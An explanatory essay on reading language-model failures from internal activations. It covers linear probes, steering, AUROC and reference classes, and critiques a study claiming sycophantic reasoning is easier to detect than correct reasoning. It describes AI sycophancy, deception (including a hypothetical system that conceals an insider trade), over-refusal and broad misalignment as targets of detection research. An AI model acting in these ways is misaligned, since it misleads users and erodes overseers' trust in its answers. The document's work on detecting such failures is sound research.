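# Why some failures of language models are easier to read in their activations than the correct behavior they replace

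## How a behavior is read from a model's activations

A language model answers 6 when asked for 18 − 12, but agrees with a user who says the answer is 5. Researchers can often find signs of such a failure in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing its reply, and some report that the signs of a correct reply are weaker. The question is whether that difference is real and, if so, why a failure should be easier to read than the correct behavior it replaces.

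The arithmetic example comes from Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*. The claim about correct replies comes most directly from Duszenko (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, a study of models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Understanding either paper requires some idea of what happens between a prompt and a reply.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

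A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces its reply one token at a time. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. That vector then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small neural network (an MLP, or multilayer perceptron) then works on each token's vector separately. Neither step replaces the vector. Each adds its result to what was already there. Leaving out a rescaling step, one layer does this to a vector h:

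h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any layer, it is the sum of the token's original vector and everything that earlier layers have added. The stream does no processing itself, but layers pass information through it, and what one layer writes there persists unless another layer deletes it. The residual stream is therefore the natural place to look for signs of what the model is about to do.

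An activation is the residual-stream vector at one layer for one token. One of Duszenko's models, an eight-billion-parameter Llama variant, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a 500-token reply yields 16,000 activations, and the researcher has to choose which to read. Duszenko took the last token of each sentence and searched the final quarter of the layers. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026), most experimenters get their clearest results nearer the middle. It cites a study of six behaviors, including sycophancy and refusal, in which layer 15 of 28 worked best.

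We have little reason to expect any one of the 4,096 coordinates to mean something by itself. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. So researchers instead look for a direction, a fixed vector w in the same space along which activations differ when the behavior differs.

### From an activation to a score

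Projection turns an activation into a single number. Multiply each coordinate of h by the matching coordinate of w and add up the products:

score = w · h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d

If w has length one, the score is how far h extends along w. A linear probe is a classifier that compares this score with a threshold.

The simplest way to find w is the difference in means. Collect activations from replies that show the behavior and from replies that do not, average each set, and subtract:

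w = (average h with the behavior) − (average h without it)

Swapping the two sets only reverses the sign of w, so determining which of the two classes is distinctive requires a third, neutral class.

A logistic probe learns its weights from the labeled examples. It computes

P(behavior | h) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and training adjusts w and b until the resulting probabilities fit the labels as well as possible.

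An invented example with two coordinates instead of 4,096 shows how the methods can give different results. The methods use replies A to D to find the directions, and reply E is held out until afterwards.

| Reply | Label | Activation (x, y) | Difference-in-means score, 3x − y | Logistic score, x − y − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | sycophantic | (4, 1) | 11 | 2 |
| B | sycophantic | (6, 3) | 15 | 2 |
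| C | correct | (1, 2) | 1 | −2 |
| D | correct | (3, 4) | 5 | −2 |
| E | correct | (5, 5) | 10 | −1 |

The sycophantic average is (5, 2) and the correct average is (2, 3), so the difference in means is w = (3, −1). The two averages score 13 and 3, and a threshold halfway between them, at 8, classifies all four points, A to D, correctly. A logistic probe trained on the same points has a different direction, (1, −1). At the scale in the table, it gives A and B a 0.88 probability of being sycophantic, and C and D 0.12.

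The two probes disagree on reply E. Its difference-in-means score of 10 is over the threshold, so that probe wrongly flags it, while the logistic probe gives it a probability of only 0.27. Within each class, the points spread along (1, 1) for reasons unrelated to sycophancy, perhaps because some replies are longer than others. The difference in means picks up part of that spread, while the logistic probe's direction is rotated away from it.

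Marks and Tegmark (2023), however, argue in *The Geometry of Truth* that a logistic probe that tilts to avoid a second feature no longer points along the concept itself. Its direction may therefore be poor for changing replies, even if it sorts them well. In the example, adding (3, −1) to the average correct activation gives the average sycophantic one, but adding any multiple of (1, −1) does not.

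### Measuring the separation

The usual measure of a direction is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In all six possible pairs of a sycophantic and a correct reply from the table, the sycophantic reply has the higher difference-in-means score, so the AUROC is 1. Yet the threshold of 8 still flags E. AUROC measures only the ranking, so it can be 1 even when the threshold is badly placed.

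Anyone who has to act on a flag also needs the false positive rate, the share of harmless examples that the probe flags, which here is one in three. Balanced accuracy is the probe's accuracy on each class, averaged across the classes. Here the probe identifies both sycophantic replies and two of the three correct ones, so its balanced accuracy is 0.83. This measure is useful when one class is much larger than the other. Duszenko's data had roughly four ordinary sentences for every sentence of interest, so a probe that labeled every sentence ordinary would be right about 80% of the time but have a balanced accuracy of 50%.

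These figures mean little on the examples used to find the direction w. With 4,096 coordinates, a linear probe can almost always separate a few thousand training points perfectly, even if the labels are random. Researchers therefore use held-out testing, scoring only examples that played no part in finding w. An off-domain test is stricter and uses an entirely different kind of material.

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, asked eight models trivia questions, objected to the answers, and looked for a direction that separates giving up a correct answer from keeping it. They scored the replies to each question using a direction fitted without that question. They compared replies only within the same question, because a probe could otherwise succeed by telling hard questions from easy ones. To measure the AUROC that the procedure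 reaches on noise, they shuffled the labels. They also ran the procedure on a distinction that any model should encode, whether the user had objected at all, and it reached an AUROC of 1.000 in every model. Given that result, a failure to find a direction for giving in is evidence that no readable direction was there.

### Steering, and why prediction is not causation

Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model generates its reply:

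h → h + αw

A positive α should strengthen the behavior and a negative α should weaken it. If the replies change as expected, the direction plays some part in producing the behavior. Otherwise, it may only be a good predictor of the behavior.

A direction might predict a behavior without causing it because it tracks something that tends to accompany the behavior, as reply length did in the invented example. Or the activation may contain the information, but later layers don't use it. For example, a model that screens résumés may represent an applicant's gender without basing its decision on it (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026, *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*).

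Marks and Tegmark measured how large the gap can be. They used both methods to find directions for truth from statements about cities, then added these directions to the activations of false statements such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'". A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones. In a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters, the logistic direction scored 0.13 and the difference in means scored 0.77, although the two probes had very similar accuracy on the same kind of statement. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.55 and 0.58. The difference-in-means effects in the smaller model look solid, since a rerun in *MURANO* (2026), which presents software for such experiments, came within 0.03 of the original figures.

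Aamir and Bin Adil ran the opposite test by removing a direction from the activations at every layer. In Qwen2.5-7B, where the direction had an AUROC of 0.778, the model gave up correct answers for wrong ones 4.8 percentage points less often, a reduction of about a quarter. They detected no effect in Llama-3.1-8B, where the AUROC was 0.710, or in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where it was below their threshold of 0.70. They conclude that a direction must predict the behavior well to affect it causally. That is plausible, but three models are little evidence for such a rule, and the uncertainty range for the smallest model (−5.9 to +2.1 points) includes the effect found in the 7B model. The safer conclusion is that a direction can pass a demanding test of prediction and still have no detectable influence on the behavior, and that the best direction they found accounts for only part of it.

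Steering also works unevenly from one prompt to the next. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested it on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about a model's behavior and personality. The average effect was in the intended direction, but steering made the intended answer less likely in about a third of cases, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the set. Steering worked best where the differences between paired examples all pointed in roughly the same direction, and badly where those directions varied widely. Changing the format of the training prompts could also produce directions at nearly right angles to each other that steered about equally well, so it is a little misleading to speak of *the* direction for a behavior.

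### The linear representation hypothesis

Everything so far assumes that a behavior corresponds to a direction in activation space. According to the linear representation hypothesis, neural networks encode concepts as such directions. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong form of the hypothesis, in which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak form, in which some features are.

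Not every feature in a language model is represented by a single direction in its activations. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles, which no single direction can capture, and that two of the models use those circles to do calendar arithmetic. These circles are not fully understood. Engels and colleagues thought that positions on the circle reflected a continuous notion of time, but Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that the weekdays behave like seven separate states arranged in a circle. Mentioning a clock time shifted a day's activation around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, although neighboring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and pushing activations along the circle barely changed the hour that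 the model predicted.

The weak form has the opposite problem, since almost nothing could refute it. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim to name the model, the layer, the feature and the data, and to state whether the feature is merely readable or also used by the model. They illustrate why the choice of feature matters with a small model trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes for black and white pieces were only 62–75% accurate. Accuracy rose to 99% when the researchers relabeled the same pieces as "mine" and "yours", which showed that the board had been linearly readable all along.

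In a comparison between a failure and correct behavior, a probe may read correct replies poorly even though the model encodes their correctness. This can happen when no single direction captures the encoding, or when the researcher's labels don't match it.

### The failures in question

The behaviors that researchers have tried to read in this way differ a good deal, and so do the definitions in use. In brief:

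- Sycophancy is agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion despite having the knowledge to answer correctly.
- Deception is inducing false beliefs in someone to secure an outcome that benefits the system, in the definition of the survey *AI Deception* (2025).
- Hallucination is the production of plausible falsehoods, as Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, define it.
- Over-refusal is declining a request that is harmless.
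- Broad misalignment is harmful or hostile behavior across many unrelated subjects, for instance after training on one narrow kind of bad example.

Deception is much harder to label than sycophancy. For sycophancy, a researcher can test whether the model answers correctly without a suggestion. Duszenko asked the model each question ten times this way and kept only the questions it answered correctly more than half the time. Deception is harder to label because a false statement may be a mistake. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a system that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit to the trade. A quarter of the time, its output describes a trade and a cover-up, even though the system did not choose the falsehood for its effect on anyone. Shkolnikov therefore reserves "deceit" for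 output that misrepresents the system's knowledge with intent both to mislead and to achieve some objective. A probe trained on labels that ignore this distinction may learn to recognize false statements, or stories about fraud, and still get a high AUROC as a deception detector.

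## What it means for a failure to be easier to read than correct behavior

Suppose that a probe separates sycophantic replies from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.95. That seems to show that sycophancy leaves a clear mark in the activations. But reversing the sign of the probe's weights turns it into a detector of correct replies, and its AUROC is still 0.95. For a logistic probe this follows because the two probabilities add up to 1:

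P(correct | h) = 1 − σ(w · h + b) = σ(−w · h − b)

The probe's evidence that sycophancy is readable is equally good evidence that correctness is readable. Showing which is easier to read requires comparing both with a third, neutral reference class.

Comparing only two classes can reveal a difference in spread. If sycophantic replies cluster tightly and correct replies scatter, the correct replies' scores may scatter too. But we still wouldn't know which class has moved away from the model's other activations, or whether both have.

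Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, raise a similar objection to probes for truth. A probe trained only on true and false statements has to place every statement on a single axis, with true at one end and false at the other. They added statements that are neither, built from invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". A difference-in-means probe classified such statements as true or false with high confidence. They then trained a separate probe to distinguish each of the three classes from the other two, and concluded from 16 models that truth and falsehood are not symmetric.

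This is close to the test needed to show an asymmetry. But the probe for falsehood has to separate false statements from both true and invented ones, so part of its success may come from distinguishing false from true, which is a symmetric comparison. A cleaner test would compare false statements only with invented ones, and true statements only with invented ones.

### Choosing the reference class

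A random sample of the model's ordinary replies may look like a natural reference class, but it can create an asymmetry out of nothing. Say the model answers correctly 90% of the time and is sycophantic otherwise. For a fixed direction, the AUROC against a mixed class is the weighted average of the AUROCs against its parts. The probe with an AUROC of 0.95 then gives

sycophantic against ordinary: 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.905

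correct against ordinary: 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.545

Both lines use the same direction, with its sign reversed in the second. Correct replies are hard to tell from ordinary ones because most ordinary replies are correct. The gap reflects how often the model fails, so it could appear even if the activations encoded the two behaviors symmetrically.

The reference class should therefore contain examples that neither fail nor do anything distinctively correct. Duszenko used neutral sentences from the model's written reasoning. He had the model finish its reasoning 20 times from just before each sentence and 20 times from just after it, and counted the sentence as neutral if the share of right answers changed by less than 50 percentage points.

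Under that cutoff, even a sentence that raises the share of right answers from 40% to 80% counts as neutral. In the Llama model, 45% of all sentences changed the share by at least 10 points, so many of the neutral ones probably push the model a little toward or away from the right answer. If more of them push toward it than away, the sentences that Duszenko classed as correct will look less distinctive than they are.

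### Four meanings of "legible"

Even with a good reference class, "easier to read" can mean several things.

**Separability** is how well a single direction separates the behavior from the reference class on unseen examples. This is the sense closest to the original claim, and AUROC measures it. When the scores in both classes follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, the AUROC depends only on d′, the gap between the two average scores divided by that standard deviation:

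AUROC = Φ(d′ / √2)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

**Concentration** is how few dimensions the behavior occupies. A common measure is the participation ratio,

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where each λ is the variance of the activations along one of a set of perpendicular directions (the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix). If the variance is equal in D directions and zero in all others, the ratio is D. With variances of 8, 1 and 1 it is 100/66, or about 1.5, because one direction dominates.

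The usual version of the ratio first subtracts the average activation of the class. This removes the most important part of the comparison between failures and correct behavior, because a failure that always moves activations by the same amount in the same direction shows up only in the average. The displacements should therefore be measured from the average of the reference class.

Sample size matters too. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show that the ordinary estimate is too low when examples are few. Under some simplifying assumptions,

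1/estimate ≈ 1/examples + 1/coordinates + 1/true value

on average. Take two classes with a true ratio of 50 in a space of 4,096 coordinates. A researcher with 1,000 examples of one class and 100 of the other would get about 47 and 33, and might conclude that the rarer behavior is more concentrated. Chun and colleagues offer a corrected estimate that removes most of this bias.

**Transfer** is whether a direction also works off-domain. A direction for wrong answers in science questions may be useless for wrong answers about history.

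**Causal control** is whether steering along the direction changes the behavior.

A behavior can be highly legible in one of these senses and barely legible in another. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, examined all four for the correctness of factual answers. Their main dataset was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In 11 models, probes separated correct from incorrect answers with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97, and they worked best when restricted to between two and eight dimensions. (This counts the dimensions useful for telling the classes apart, which is not the same as a participation ratio.)

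Probes trained on TruthfulQA transferred poorly. On three other question sets, they averaged between 0.39 and 0.66, depending on the model. On a fourth, HaluEval, they scored 0.18 to 0.47, although a probe trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99. In the instruction-tuned models, training on several datasets at once raised the average on new ones to between 0.73 and 0.91, so poor transfer from a single dataset is weak evidence that no shared direction exists. Steering had a modest effect. In Qwen2-7B, the error rate went from 61% at one extreme of steering strength to 52% at the other, while steering along a random direction changed it by less than a percentage point.

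Correctness is therefore very easy to read by the first measure but hardly readable by single-dataset transfer. None of these results shows whether the correct or the incorrect answers are the distinctive ones, because Cho and colleagues compared them only with each other.

Separability and steering are more closely related. Braun and colleagues found that steering worked better on question sets where the two kinds of answer were further apart, in units of d′, along the line joining their averages. But a behavior can have an identifiable cause even if no single direction controls it. In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied models that report objects that aren't in a picture. Scaling down the output of selected components reduced these errors by up to 76%, while applying fixed directions to the same components consistently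 reduced them less.

### Equal displacement, unequal legibility

A small invented example shows how two behaviors can lie equally far from the reference class and still differ in all four senses.

Suppose each coordinate of the reference activations is an independent normal random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Every failure has the same kind of noise plus a shift of 3 along a single failure axis. Every correct reply has that noise plus a shift of 3 along one of ten other axes, which are equally common and perpendicular to each other and to the failure axis. For example, the model might mark correct arithmetic on one axis and correct history on another.

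Start with failures against the reference class. The difference in means points along the failure axis, where failures score 3 on average and reference examples score 0. The standard deviation is 1 in both classes, so

AUROC = Φ(3 / √2) = Φ(2.12) ≈ 0.98

For correct replies against the reference class, each of the ten axes has a shift of 3 in a tenth of the cases, so the average shift is 0.3 on every axis. A vector of length one in that direction has 1/√10, or about 0.316, in each of the ten coordinates. Whichever axis a correct reply uses, its average score is 3 × 0.316 = 0.95, and

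AUROC = Φ(0.95 / √2) = Φ(0.67) ≈ 0.75

No other single direction does better. Putting more weight on a few axes helps with the replies that use them but hurts more on the rest.

When the comparison is between failures and correct replies, the difference in means is 3 on the failure axis and −0.3 on each of the other ten. Its length is √(9 + 10 × 0.09) = √9.9, or 3.15. Failures score 9/3.15 = 2.86 on average and correct replies score −0.9/3.15 = −0.29. The gap is 3.15, which gives

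AUROC = Φ(3.15 / √2) = Φ(2.22) ≈ 0.99

This is the highest of the three figures, but it can't be used to detect an asymmetry, because it would be the same if failures used the ten axes and correct replies used the single one.

| | Failures | Correct replies |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each shift | 3 | 3 |
| AUROC against the reference class | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Participation ratio of the shifts | 1 | 10 |
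| AUROC in a new domain | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Distance from the target after steering | 0 | 2.85 |

For the transfer row, we assume that each domain has its own axis for correct replies, while failures share one axis across domains. A direction learned from correct arithmetic replies then ranks correct history replies no better than chance.

The last row shows the result of adding the average shift to the average reference activation. For failures, the result is exactly the center of the failing examples. For correct replies, it is a point with 0.3 on each axis, which is 2.85 away from the center of any correct group. The distance was 3 before steering, and making the shift larger or smaller doesn't bring the point closer.

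The participation ratios in the table describe the shifts without the noise. In whole activations with 4,096 coordinates, the noise would obscure the difference, giving ratios of about 4,017 and 4,088. To measure concentration, a researcher therefore has to subtract the variation already present in the reference class.

Correct replies in this example are diffuse but still detectable. A detector that uses the largest of the ten coordinates as its score reaches an AUROC of about 0.92 against the reference class. A linear probe cannot use this score because it cannot compute a maximum.

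A test for whether a class is scattered can miss the scatter. Cho and colleagues replaced the single average of each class with two or three cluster centers. Detection became 1.3 to 2.4 percentage points worse, and they concluded that correct answers and incorrect answers each form one cluster. However, they worked within a small subspace chosen to separate the two classes. In the ten-axis example, projecting onto the direction that separates failures from correct replies gives correct replies the same average score whichever axis they use, so the ten groups would look like one.

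### How a false asymmetry can arise

The ten-axis example has a real asymmetry built into it. A researcher can also produce one by accident.

The simplest way is to have **more examples of one class**. A direction estimated from few examples contains more noise, so it separates new examples less well. Suppose that two behaviors each shift activations by 3 along an axis of their own, in 4,096 dimensions with the same unit noise as before. A perfectly estimated direction would give both an AUROC of 0.98. With n examples, the average score along the estimated direction is instead about

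9 / √(9 + 4,096/n)

Duszenko's Llama data has 1,462 sycophantic sentences and 360 correct ones. With those numbers of examples, the AUROCs would be 0.97 and 0.92, respectively. Duszenko weighted the smaller class more heavily, which stops the probe from ignoring that class but adds no information about its direction. The size of the effect will differ in real activations, because their noise is far from uniform. An easy way to check it is to discard examples until both classes are the same size. Having fewer examples makes a class look less separable, but also more concentrated as measured by the participation ratio.

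Prompts that name the behavior are a risk whenever researchers have to provoke a failure. If every failing example follows an instruction to flatter the user or to lie, a probe may learn to detect the instruction. Correct and neutral replies need no instruction, so they share no such mark. The problem is worse for deception, where even the labels are hard to get right. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), a study of how models judge characters in short stories, uses stories that don't name the property under test. It also varies the wording and characters, and leaves whole types of scenario out of training.

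**Telltale words** can have the same effect without any instruction. In Duszenko's data, the word "user" is ten times as common in sycophantic sentences as in correct ones. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, show that such cues can be enough for a probe to reach high accuracy. Their probes separated harmful requests from harmless ones with more than 98% accuracy on held-out requests from the same datasets. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, exceeded 95% in most cases.

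Wang and colleagues then made the harmful requests harmless while keeping their grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes still flagged most of them as harmful. On one set of requests, accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 99.5% to 20.6%, then recovered to 96.0% when the researchers reworded the same harmless requests. On new datasets, the probes made the opposite error and missed harmful requests. One probe for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had 99.4% accuracy on the kind of data it was trained on but detected only 0.4% of the harmful requests in another collection.

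The obvious control is a classifier that sees only the text. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* uses one based on sequences of three to five characters, and *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting benchmark questions in a model's training data, calls for the strongest possible classifier based on the surface differences between the two sets. Researchers testing for asymmetry should run this control on both comparisons with the reference class. If failures are easier to recognize from their wording alone, a gap between the two probes may reflect that wording rather than how the model represents its errors.

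**Unequal variety** is harder to deal with because it may be an artifact of the dataset or the phenomenon itself. If a dataset contains one kind of failure and ten kinds of correct reply, correct replies will look diffuse whatever the model does. But there may really be many more ways to be right than to give in to a user. One way to find out is to compare failures with each kind of correct reply separately. In the ten-axis example, correct replies that use one axis are as readable as failures, with an AUROC of 0.98. If the model encoded all correct behavior weakly, there would be a gap even within a single kind.

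Failures can also be varied. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compares giving in on matters of fact with giving in on matters of opinion. Linear probes separated the two with an AUROC of 1.00 in both models tested, and did about as well on the two matching kinds of non-sycophantic reply. In Gemma-3-12B, steering with a direction from one kind of sycophancy changed the rate of the other by up to 64% and 82%, about as much as steering within the same kind (68% and 80%). In Llama-3.1-8B, the effects across kinds were much weaker, at 11% and 19% against 22% and 59%. So, at least in some models, probes can perfectly separate two kinds of sycophancy that a single direction controls. Whether a failure counts as one thing or several therefore depends on whether legibility means separation by probes or control by steering.

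### What a probe can separate by luck

Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, worked out how many arbitrary labelings a linear probe can fit on its own training examples. Take N points and assign each to one of two classes, which can happen in 2^N ways. Let d be the number of values the probe can adjust, including its threshold. Provided the points have no special alignment, such as three on one line in a plane, the number of labelings that a hyperplane can separate perfectly is

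C(N, d) = 2 × [ (N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1) ]

*Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) gives a short proof that adds one point at a time. If a hyperplane that separates the existing points can pass through the new one, moving the hyperplane slightly puts the new point in either class, so one labeling becomes two. Otherwise the new point's class is fixed. Requiring the hyperplane to pass through a given point removes one adjustable value, so the number of labelings that double is C(N, d−1). Hence C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1), and repeating this step gives the formula.

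A line in a plane has d = 3. It can separate every labeling of three points, 14 of the 16 labelings of four points, and 32 of the 64 labelings of six. In general, for N points, every labeling is separable when N ≤ d, and exactly half are when N = 2d.

For activations with 4,096 coordinates, d is 4,097. A linear probe can therefore fit any labeling of 4,097 points and half of all labelings of 8,194. That share falls from about 98% at 8,000 points to about 1% at 8,400. With a few thousand examples, a probe could perfectly separate either failures or correct replies from the reference class on the training data, so training accuracy would not reveal any asymmetry between them.

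Real activations are less flexible than this. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) extends the result to data that occupy only part of the space. If the activations spanned 500 dimensions, the halfway point for hyperplanes through the origin would be 1,000 points. So 8,194 is the most points a probe could separate by luck, and the true figure is probably lower.

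Held-out tests work because fitting random labels doesn't help classify a new point. Cover called a point ambiguous if its class depends on which of the hyperplanes that fit the training labels is used. With 8,194 randomly labeled points in 4,096 dimensions, about 98% of new points would be ambiguous even when the training labels happen to be separable. *To See or To Please* (2026) reports a direct check on three models that process both images and text. A probe trained on the activations to detect whether the model had received the image reached at least 0.99 balanced accuracy at its best layer. With random labels on the activations from the image condition, the same kind of probe averaged between 0.478 and 0.486 on held-out data.

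Holding out examples does not help with an artifact present in both halves of the data, as the word-counting results show. It also fails if near-copies end up on both sides of the split. Cho and colleagues kept all the answers to a question on the same side, and sentences from a single conversation also need to stay together.

### A checklist for claims of asymmetry

- Did the researchers compare failing and correct examples separately with the same reference class, and does that class really contain neither?
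- Which sense of legibility did they measure: separability, concentration, transfer or causal control?
- Does the gap remain with equal numbers of examples, and when they compare one kind of failure with one kind of correct reply?
- Did the failures occur without prompts that name or request them?
- Does the probe beat a classifier that sees only the text, in both comparisons?
- Did they keep related examples on the same side of the split, and do shuffled labels give chance performance?
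- Does the gap hold off-domain, and is it larger than its own uncertainty?

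## Sycophancy compared with correct reasoning

Duszenko looked for the asymmetry in the sentence where a model's written reasoning turns toward the user's wrong answer. In one conversation, the user mentions that a tsunami destroyed their grandmother's village, then asks which geological events are most common where tectonic plates meet and suggests tidal waves and sedimentation. The model's reasoning at first favored the right answer, earthquakes and volcanoes, but its fifth sentence brought up the village and shifted toward tidal waves. Before that sentence, the model gave the right answer about 220 times the probability of the user's suggestion, and after it, the suggestion was about 11 times as probable as the right answer.

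Duszenko calls such a sentence a sycophantic anchor. A correct anchor instead commits the model to the right answer despite the suggestion. If sycophancy is easier to read, a linear probe should separate sycophantic anchors from neutral sentences better than it separates correct anchors from neutral sentences.

### Finding the decisive sentences

The questions come from school science exams. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a conversation around each one, in which the user shares a worry or personal stake, then asks the question and suggests a wrong answer. The conversations include this lead-up because the models rarely agreed with the wrong answer without it.

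Duszenko measured the effect of each sentence from the 20 endings that the model wrote from just before it and the 20 from just after it, which are called counterfactual rollouts. If acc is the share of rollouts that reach the right answer, the importance of sentence k is

Imp(k) = acc(sentences 1 to k−1) − acc(sentences 1 to k)

If 16 of 20 endings are correct without a sentence and 4 of 20 are correct with it, the sentence's importance is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A sentence is a sycophantic anchor if its importance is 0.5 or more, a correct anchor if it is −0.5 or less, and neutral in between.

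This took over 200,000 rollouts for 509 conversations of about 20 sentences each. The model gave in to the user in 101 of the conversations and answered correctly in the other 408.

The knowledge filter keeps questions that the model usually answers correctly without pressure. It is fairly loose, since a question passes even if the model gets it right only six times out of ten, so some of the "sycophantic" answers may be ordinary mistakes that happen to match the user's suggestion.

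Duszenko trained probes on four models. Three are distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning they learned to imitate that larger model's reasoning. The fourth, Falcon-H1R, is a hybrid that carries some information in a separate running memory (a state-space component) as well as in the residual stream. The table gives balanced accuracy.

| Model | Sycophantic vs neutral | Correct vs neutral | Gap (points) | Sycophantic vs correct |
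|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 77.5% | 64.0% | 13.5 | 84.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76.9% | 70.6% | 6.3 | 73.8% |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 75.5% | 72.2% | 3.3 | 79.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 73.2% | 70.1% | 3.1 | 76.1% |

In all four models, probes identify sycophantic anchors more accurately than correct ones, which Duszenko attributes to the model having to suppress the right answer. But only the Llama model's results come close to supporting the claim that correct reasoning leaves no clear mark. In the other three, a probe identifies correct anchors with 70–72% accuracy, only slightly below its accuracy for sycophantic ones.

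An early version of the paper put the asymmetry at 20.6 points, the difference between 84.6% and 64.0%. The published version still presents those two figures side by side, although they come from different contrasts. The 84.6% is the accuracy of telling sycophantic anchors from correct ones, so it measures detection of correct anchors as much as detection of sycophantic ones. The 64.0% should be compared with 77.5% instead.

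### How much of the gap might be an artifact

The experiment avoids a common problem because no prompt asks for flattery and both kinds of anchor arise in the same kind of conversation. It is weaker on sample size, because the Llama data contain only 360 correct anchors, compared with 1,462 sycophantic ones.

To see how much this could matter, suppose again that the two behaviors lie at the same distance D from neutral text, with unit noise in every coordinate. With n examples and a threshold halfway between the classes, the accuracy of a difference-in-means probe is about

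Φ(g/2), where g = D² / √(D² + 4,096/n)

A distance of 1.98 gives 77.5% with 1,462 examples, which matches the figure for sycophancy. With 360 examples, the same distance gives 69%. The difference in the number of examples could therefore produce about 8 points of the 13.5-point gap by itself, though probably fewer in real activations, where the noise is less even.

The smaller gaps are also close to their uncertainty. In Qwen-7B, the two accuracies vary by 1.4 and 1.0 points across ten random splits, so a gap of 3.1 points is less than two standard deviations from zero. This understates the uncertainty, because all ten splits draw on the same conversations. Duszenko describes the splits as random and doesn't mention keeping sentences from one conversation together. If the 1,462 anchors come from about a hundred conversations, a probe could learn to recognize the conversations.

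The activations at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything, already show some sign of sycophancy. In the Llama model, a probe for sycophancy is right 55% of the time at that point and 73% of the time at the anchor, which supports the paper's conclusion that sycophancy builds up during reasoning. In Qwen-1.5B, however, the probe's accuracy rises only from 68% to 77%, so most of the signal it detects is present before the reasoning starts.

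**Wording** is another candidate. Duszenko compared the probes with a text classifier that weights each word by how often it appears in a sentence and how rare it is elsewhere. With the anchor threshold lowered to 0.2, the results were:

| Model | Probe | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 91.9% | 76.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 75.2% | 72.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 74.0% | 74.4% |
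| Falcon-H1R-7B | 67.2% | 75.9% |

At the usual threshold of 0.5, the probes lead by 5.1 points in Qwen-7B and 3.1 in Qwen-1.5B. So the Llama activations clearly contain information missing from the words, while in the other models the advantage is small or negative. Duszenko doesn't report separate text results for the two neutral comparisons, so differences in wording could explain the gaps of 3 to 6 points.

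The Falcon results also conflict. Duszenko suggests that this model keeps the signal in its state-space memory, because probes at layers 21, 27 and 34 score exactly 50%. But the 79.3% in the first table is also from layer 34. I would give the Falcon row little weight until this is resolved.

### Why correct traces contain few anchors

In the Llama model, 87% of the sycophantic traces contain at least one anchor, compared with 13% of the correct ones. Duszenko concludes that sycophantic reasoning depends on pivotal sentences while correct reasoning is distributed. That would be a good reason for correct reasoning to be harder to read. However, one kind of trace can shift further than the other.

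Since 408 of the 509 conversations ended correctly, the model's average chance of being right before it started reasoning was about 80%. A sentence can lower that by 50 points but can't raise it by 50, so a correct anchor is possible only once the chance has dropped to 50% or below.

The model's high starting accuracy limits how many correct traces can contain an anchor. The rollouts use the same model and settings as the original trace, so traces whose chance of a correct answer drops to 50% or less should end wrongly at least half the time. Only 101 traces ended wrongly, so at most about 101 correct traces, or 25% of them, can have dropped that far and recovered. The observed share of correct traces with an anchor, 13%, is about half of that maximum, whereas every sycophantic trace could contain one. Most of the contrast could therefore come from the model's high starting accuracy.

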